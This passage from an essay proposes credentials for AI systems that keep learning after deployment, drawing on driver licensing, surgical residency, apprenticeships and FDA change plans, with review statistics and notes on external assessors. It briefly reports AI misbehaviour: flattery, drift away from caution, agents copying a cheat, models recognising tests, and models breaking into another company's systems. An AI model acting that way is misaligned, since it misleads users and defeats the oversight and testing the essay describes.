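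Without change plans, regulators would have to review every important update or require manufacturers to keep their models locked. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a critical study of AI governance, praises the plans for setting the limits of acceptable change beforehand. The manufacturer also has to choose its pass marks before it knows the results. Innolitics compares this to writing a program's tests before its code, "but you're getting your tests pre-approved".

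Such a commitment could have helped OpenAI in April 2025. If a plan had included a test for flattery and the new version of GPT-4o had failed, its popularity in the A/B test would not have been a reason to release it.

A plan can also limit a system's learning without listing everything it might learn. CodeBot's developer could let it pick up any programming language or customer's style, but require every version to refuse requests for malware as reliably as the tested version did. Testers would know the correct response, since CodeBot should refuse every such request. The requirement would protect this safeguard while the rest of the system changed, but it would not catch harms that nobody had thought of.

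When no good test exists, a developer can limit learning to the parts of a system that don't make the most dangerous decisions. In December 2025, the FDA cleared UpDoc, a device that uses a language model. Innolitics describes it as a conversational interface around a fixed protocol. A learning device with the same design could get better at explaining a treatment without being able to change the dose.

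## What the cases share, and what a credential would contain

Teenage drivers, surgical residents and apprentice electricians all learn by doing real work while someone else guards against their worst mistakes. The teenager may not drive at night, the resident operates with an attending in the room, and the apprentice wires a house beside a journeyworker. A change plan provides a similar safeguard for a medical device, because the manufacturer has to set the tests before it changes the product. The table compares these schemes with the practice of AI companies that update a model on their own authority, as Cursor did with Composer and OpenAI did with ChatGPT.

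| | Young driver | Surgical resident | Apprentice | Device with a change plan | Composer and ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the permission covers | One person, for driving in general | One person, task by task | A training programme and the people who complete it | One version and a short list of future changes | No outside permission |
| Who supervises | A licensed adult at first, later only the police | The attending | A journeyworker | The manufacturer, which answers to the FDA | The company |
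| What earns more freedom | Time, a test and in some places a clean record | Case numbers and entrustment decisions | Hours, tests or both | Passing the tests in the plan | Good results on the company's own tests |
| What takes it away | Violations or crashes | Poor ratings or a frailer patient | Cancellation for good cause, or the programme's loss of registration | A failed test, which blocks the update | A fault that staff or users notice |
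| Who answers for harm | The driver | The attending, for the patient's care | The sponsor or employer | The manufacturer | Largely unsettled |
| What follows a failure | Penalties, up to loss of the licence | The attending takes over and supervises more closely | The sponsor gets 30 days to correct a fault in the programme | The old version stays in use, and a breach of the plan can lead to seizure | The company restores an older version or changes the reward |

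The schemes for people check a learner closely at first and seldom afterwards. Most drivers never take another test once they have a full licence, because people tend to keep what they have learned. A device's change plan has no stages of independence but requires a test of every new version. A learning AI system needs both close checks at first and a test of every new version, since it can gain skill through practice, as a resident does, and lose it in an update, as a device can.

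Drivers, surgeons, apprentices and device makers also answer to an outside body that can refuse permission. No such body had to approve the flattering version of GPT-4o.

### Where the human model breaks

If an AI system keeps learning, an examination taken on Friday may not describe it accurately on Monday. A surgeon who can remove a gallbladder on Friday can almost certainly still do it on Monday, but Composer's five-hour cycle could produce a dozen new versions over the same weekend. The agents in the drift experiments lost some of their caution through ordinary work.

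Passing a bad model does more damage than passing a bad driver, because the issuer releases every copy of the model at once. Copies tend to make the same mistakes on the same cases, so one copy is a poor check on another. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) lists as an open question how independent AI judges must be from the system they judge before anyone can rely on their verdict. A bad lesson can also spread among copies through a shared record, as happened when agents read a teammate's successful cheat.

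Teenagers know when an examiner is in the car, but crash statistics later show what the driving test missed. AI models are getting better at telling tests from real conversations, so a credential's issuer would also have to examine some of the work a model does for real customers.

In other ways, a model is much easier to supervise than a surgical resident. A developer can have a saved model repeat the same task 300 times in one morning, or restore it to an earlier state after a bad week, neither of which a hospital can do with a resident. Testers can run copies of the model through simulated emergencies without putting patients at risk. They can also compare a copy that learned from a month of work with one that did not, to see what the month changed. Software could therefore meet a standard that would be unreasonable for a surgeon, such as 3,000 supervised cases of one kind.

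Human schemes also rely on people already having decent values. A new resident has had more than 20 years of upbringing and schooling and rarely needs to learn that patients shouldn't come to harm, so residency can concentrate on skill. A model's values are less settled, because narrow training can make it misbehave in unrelated areas. An issuer would therefore have to retest a model's dispositions whenever the model learned a new skill.

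The threat of losing a licence doesn't work on software, so the penalty has to fall on a company or person. Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025) uses British law on self-driving cars as a model. When the car drives itself, the law holds the manufacturer or software developer responsible instead of the person in the driver's seat. Compulsory insurance pays the victim quickly, and the insurer recovers the money from whoever was at fault. Interface proposes moving liability from users to developers as AI agents act more independently.

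Continual learning complicates liability because, as Oxford Martin AIGI points out, harm could come from the original training, later learning or the two together. Paying the victim first and then using the training records to divide the cost would at least prevent a dispute over the cause from delaying compensation.

### The contents of a credential

A credential for a learning system would be a revocable statement by an accountable body that the system may do named tasks under named conditions. Researchers have already designed credentials for AI agents, but often for systems that don't change. *AgentDID* (2026), a scheme for proving an agent's identity, includes a sample credential, which the issuer signs so that others can verify it. The sample records an overall benchmark score of 0.785 out of 1, with 0.82 for planning and 0.75 for using tools. The planning score goes out of date once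 the agent learns something new about planning, and a hospital or bank would also want to know what the agent may do and who can stop it.

The table sets out a fuller credential for CodeBot, the hypothetical coding assistant. All the figures are invented.

| Entry | CodeBot's credential |
|---|---|
| Tasks | Fix bugs in web applications, but release nothing to the public |
| Conditions | Work only on copies of customers' programs, with no password for a live database |
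| Supervision level | Engineers approve every change to payment code and review 50 other fixes a day afterwards |
| Permitted updates | Changes to weights based on users' reactions, at most every five hours, and notes in plain language |
| Drift limits | At most half a percentage point more bad fixes than the tested version, and no measurable loss of refusals |
| Logs | The training data, the reward rules, the test results and every reviewed fix |
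| Saved states | The tested version and every version from the past 30 days, with their memory stores |
| Expiry | 30 days |
| Grounds for suspension | A confirmed breach of a drift limit, an undisclosed change to the reward or missing logs |
| Accountable bodies | The issuer, which can suspend the credential, and the developer, which pays for harm |

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends registering many of the same things, including an agent's owner, tools and memory stores. It argues that the strongest design combines a lasting identity record with narrow, short-lived authority to act. CodeBot's record, for example, could last for years while its permission to access a customer's code expired every night unless the issuer renewed it. Under this scheme, a credential can be registered, active, suspended or retired. Suspending an agent would stop its work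 without deleting the records that investigators need.

The same work treats a changed model as a trigger for revocation. That is sensible for an agent that should stay the same, but it would revoke CodeBot's credential within five hours. The entries on permitted updates and drift limits separate the changes an issuer has accepted from the ones it hasn't, as a change plan does for a medical device.

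The expiry date should depend on how fast the system has been drifting. Oxford Martin AIGI wants evaluators to report how long their results will stay valid. If CodeBot's rate of bad fixes has never risen by more than a tenth of a point in a week, and the limit is a rise of half a point, reaching it would take about five weeks at that pace, so 30 days is reasonable. A system with no such history would need a much earlier date.

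*Delegation Rights* (2026) proposes making certification specific to a task and holding the provider responsible for work outside the permitted scope, misleading claims of compliance and missing logs. Liability for missing logs is especially important for a learning system, because without it a developer could benefit from losing the only evidence of what the system had learned.

A weak entry can also go unnoticed in a long list. *AI Sandboxes* (Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo, 2026) proposes that a claim about a deployed system should be no stronger than the weakest evidence it depends on. If CodeBot's developer had run thousands of drift tests but had never tried restoring a saved version, the issuer should not count on rollback when deciding how much freedom to allow CodeBot.

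### Checkpoint, running copy or learning process

An issuer also has to decide what the credential attaches to.

| Object | What the issuer examines | When the credential lapses | Where it fits best |
|---|---|---|---|
| A checkpoint | One saved set of weights | At the next change to the weights | Dangerous tasks, with rare updates |
| A running copy and its history | The copy's weights, memories, settings and past work | When its record deteriorates or someone resets it | An assistant that learns from one customer |
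| A learning process | The data, rewards, tests and rollback behind every version | When the developer changes the process or it produces bad versions | A shared model with frequent updates |

A checkpoint is the easiest of these to identify, because a digital fingerprint shows whether two sets of weights match. But *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) points out that memory settings, instructions and access to information can change what a fixed model does across sessions. It recommends testing whole histories of use, with pauses, disagreements and changes of topic, in the configuration customers get. A checkpoint credential should therefore either require that the system have no memory store or limit what the store may contain.

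Attaching the credential to a running copy and its history comes closest to how hospitals credential surgeons. This suits an assistant that has spent a year learning one firm's habits, since tests of other copies would reveal little about it. It is harder to apply when somebody duplicates the assistant. The two copies start out identical, so the old record describes both, but it becomes less accurate for each as they learn separately. The new copy could inherit the permission with an earlier expiry date, then build its own record. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes a public registry that would let a bank, for example, check an agent's credentials and trace its owner. A registry could also record which copy came from which.

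For a model like Composer, which changes every few hours and serves everyone, only the learning process lasts long enough to examine. *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (2026), a survey of robots that improve after deployment, treats safety as a property of the process of change rather than of any single version. Apprenticeship agencies similarly focus on the process when they register a training programme.

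But the science behind such a credential is immature. The humanoid survey found no current system with a mechanism to protect safety-critical skills from damage by other updates. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* adds that a process can preserve old skills without preserving safety limits, and that a fault may seem fixed only because current tests no longer detect it. An issuer that certifies a process should therefore also name a fully tested checkpoint as a baseline for measuring drift and a version to restore.

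### What 300 clean reviews show

Suppose CodeBot's engineers review a random 50 of its fixes each day and find no errors in the first 300. If the true error rate is p and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing no errors in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest error rate that still leaves a 5 percent chance of a clean record is about

p = 3/n.

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule to surgeons when some were claiming that their keyhole operations had no deaths or complications. The rule puts CodeBot's error rate below about 1 percent, with 95 percent confidence. The engineers would need about 3,000 clean reviews to show that the rate is below 0.1 percent.

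| Reviews without an error | Highest plausible error rate | Time at 50 reviews a day | Versions released in that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26 percent | 5 hours | 1 |
| 100 | 3 percent | 2 days | About 10 |
| 300 | 1 percent | 6 days | About 29 |
| 3,000 | 0.1 percent | 60 days | 288 |

The figure for ten reviews comes from the exact formula because the short rule is meant for more than 30 cases. The row for 100 applies to the first stage of Nolla's acne service in Utah. Even if the service made no errors in that stage, its true error rate could still be three in every hundred patients.

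Requiring zero errors also rejects many good systems. A version that makes a mistake in 0.5 percent of cases, half the permitted rate, would complete 300 reviews without an error only 22 percent of the time. The developer could instead plan for about 475 reviews and allow one error, which supports the same 1 percent limit, but it must choose the plan before seeing any results.

CodeBot is updated every five hours, so each version gets only about ten reviews. The developer can't simply add up the reviews of 29 versions, because each update may change the probability of error. The textbook *Statistics for Business* explains that the rule requires this probability to be constant and the cases to be independent.

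### Slower updates, pooled evidence or a certified process

The simplest response is to update less often. CodeBot would need six days of reviews to support a limit of 1 percent, so if its developer replaced a version after a week, that version would have only one day of certified work. Monthly updates would suit that limit better. A limit of 0.1 percent would require a version to last well beyond two months.

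The developer could shorten the wait by having a new version of CodeBot draft fixes in the background while the old version served customers. Engineers would review the drafts, and the new version would take over once it had enough clean reviews. But customers wouldn't see the drafts, so the new version would have to learn from outdated reactions to the old one.

Slow updates carry safety risks too. *Position* (2026), which argues for continual learning in deployed systems, maintains that a fixed system in a changing world either degrades unsafely or needs people to intervene, which has its own risks. A version of CodeBot frozen for two months might keep recommending a software library after someone had found a security hole in it. This objection is weaker when the system needs only a new fact, because a developer can put a warning about the library in a readable note without changing the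 weights.

Pooling the evidence keeps the updates fast. If engineers review 300 fixes from 29 versions and find no errors, the average error rate across those fixes is below about 1 percent. The newest version could still be much worse than the average. If it suddenly got one fix in ten wrong, its own ten reviews would show nothing amiss 35 percent of the time. The pooled record therefore needs a drift limit:

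error rate of the newest version ≤ 3/n + d,

where d is the most by which the newest version's error rate can exceed the average for the pool. With 300 clean reviews and a d of half a percentage point, the limit for the newest version is 1.5 percent. Detecting a change that small takes about 4,000 probes per version, which is feasible if software can mark the answers, though the test would still miss one such change in five. The calculation also fails if the probes don't resemble customers' bugs, or if CodeBot recognises them as tests.

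An issuer certifying the process could use the same arithmetic, counting versions instead of fixes. If it thoroughly tested 300 successive versions and none broke the limits, it could conclude that the process produces a bad version less than about 1 percent of the time, provided the process stayed the same. At CodeBot's pace, 300 versions would take 63 days. Testers could finish sooner by letting 300 copies learn side by side in simulation, as Pacchiardi and colleagues propose, but the result would then depend on how closely the simulated users resembled real ones.

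A rate of 1 percent would still allow one bad version about every three weeks. That may be acceptable for CodeBot, because it works on copies of programs and its developer can restore an earlier version within hours. It would not be acceptable for an AI that prescribes drugs without a physician's approval, since a few hours of bad prescriptions could do permanent harm. The prescribing system should have a credential for a fixed checkpoint, even though this makes updates slow. CodeBot could have a credential for its learning process, supported by pooled reviews and a drift limit.

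### Who could issue credentials

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* proposes a related autonomy certificate, which would state the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may work. The paper defines five levels by the user's role, from lowest to highest: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. An operator makes the plans and the agent helps on request, while an observer can only watch and press an emergency switch.

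To get a certificate, a developer would submit a working agent and an autonomy case, a structured argument, with evidence, that the agent behaves at the stated level and no higher. An outside body would then run its own private tests. This could be a government institute such as UK AISI, a non-profit such as METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, or a commercial firm.

A change to the agent's model, prompts, tools or working environment can invalidate the certificate. The developer then has to renew it, although minor updates could go through a faster review. Composer would have needed about 144 renewals a month, so a learning system's certificate would have to permit some kinds of update in advance.

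The proposed test of autonomy also measures how much an agent can do alone, rather than how safe it is. Evaluators give the agent increasing amounts of help until it reaches a set success rate, then assign a level based on how much help it needed. An agent that needs no help could still do harm, such as deleting a customer's database, so deciding how much freedom to allow it requires separate evidence about harm.

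No widely trusted issuer of agent credentials exists yet. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) compares this gap to the one Let's Encrypt filled for websites by issuing free, automated security certificates, and suggests that a standards body with government funding might do the same for agents. It also notes that when many organisations rely on a credential and no central service stays in touch with them, the issuer cannot reliably tell them all that the credential has been withdrawn. Short expiry dates help, but they work poorly for long-running agents. The problem matters less for a model that runs only on its developer's servers, because the issuer can order the developer to stop it.

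An issuer that certified a learning process would need access inside the company. Since GPT-4, OpenAI has let outsiders test early checkpoints before release, according to its *strengthening safety with external testing*. On 22 September 2026 it offered to let them assess models during training as well. Ten days earlier, Sam Altman had promised evaluators desks, badges, laptops and the right to publish, according to *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training* (Constantin, 2026).

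OpenAI also asked these assessors to check whether training methods reinforce deception or reward hacking, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). The company defined a safety claim as a specific assertion that evidence can test, with the risks, conditions, assumptions and limits spelled out. Each entry in a credential could take that form.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why tests of the final checkpoint are not enough. Some of the worst risks may arise while a company uses a model internally, and many depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use. Apollo argues that testing the final checkpoint could not have caught the incident in which OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, because the trouble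 began much earlier in development.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four assessors: Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months, partly to find out whether training encourages models to subvert human control. According to the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), METR will use sampled checkpoints and monitoring records to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. Both assessments concern how a model develops, which an issuer would need to know before certifying a learning process.

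The pilots give assessors much less power than the issuer of a credential would need. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project in which OpenAI decides whether to grant requests for more access, may ask for redactions, and does not allow Transluce to publish results about models OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce takes no payment, will report which requests OpenAI declined, and will give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. But the published terms give Transluce no authority to stop a model's training or release.

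NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes the researcher Sydney Von Arx, who complained that the assessors have narrow access and can't read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. That is a fair defence of a pilot but would be a poor defence of a permanent arrangement.

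A six-week visit would also be too short for CodeBot, which would go through about 200 versions during the visit and keep changing afterwards. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* is a better precedent because it assesses companies instead of single models, and METR designed the exercise to be repeated periodically, whether or not there has been a new release.

The remaining difficulty is funding. Constantin reports that Anthropic will pay at least $1 billion over five years to Accenture, whose staff will evaluate Anthropic. Anthropic said that such money should come from pooled or government sources, which do not exist yet. An issuer of credentials should not depend on a single developer's goodwill for its income. A regulator could charge every developer a fee, choose the assessors and keep the power to suspend a credential, leaving the technical work to groups such as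 METR and Apollo.

### Cost, false assurance and incumbents

Close review of every version would be expensive. To review 300 fixes from each five-hour version, CodeBot's developer would need 1,440 reviews a day. At three minutes each, with six hours of reviewing per person, that would take 12 engineers. A careful review of a code change can easily take half an hour, which would require 120 engineers, and a limit of 0.1 percent would require ten times as many. Few companies would pay for that, so close review makes sense only for tasks where a mistake does serious damage. Pooling, automated probes and slower updates would reduce the cost for other tasks.

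Cursory reviews can be worse than no review if people trust them. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) argues that a person who merely approves an automated decision may provide only the appearance of oversight. Reviewers have to understand a system well enough to detect its failures. Manheim and Homewood use code as an example of how difficult this is, because even a program's developers often don't understand the full effects of a change.

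If reviewers catch only a share s of the errors, the limit in the 300-case calculation becomes 3/(s × n). If engineers miss half of CodeBot's errors, for example, 300 apparently clean reviews would rule out only an error rate above 2 percent. The issuer could estimate s by planting known errors among the fixes, though planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones.

Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reported many questions about the state of outside evaluators' science and their independence from the companies. A credential would mislead people less if it gave its result as a number for a named task, such as "below 2 percent on reviewed bug fixes", and never called the system safe.

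Credentials can also protect people and companies already in the market from competition, much as critics say apprenticeship ratios do. *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment* (2026) describes how this could happen in the professions. The law still requires a licensed doctor to prescribe and a licensed engineer to approve a bridge, even as AI does more of the work. The price stays tied to the number of licence holders while the cost of the work falls sharply, and the licence holders keep the difference. If they also controlled the credentials for AI, they would have a reason to set standards that no AI could meet.

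Large AI companies could similarly gain from standards that only they can afford to meet. An issuer can limit this by publishing its tests, accepting evidence from any qualified assessor and basing the amount of review on the task's danger rather than the developer's size. The professions should still be involved, since surgeons know best what counts as a surgical error. They could define the errors while a separate body decided which systems had met the standard. The paper also suggests certifying particular ways of working with AI. For example, a credential might cover an engineer and CodeBot fixing bugs together. That would give engineers a reason to want CodeBot certified, but the issuer would have to check that the engineers still read CodeBot's fixes.
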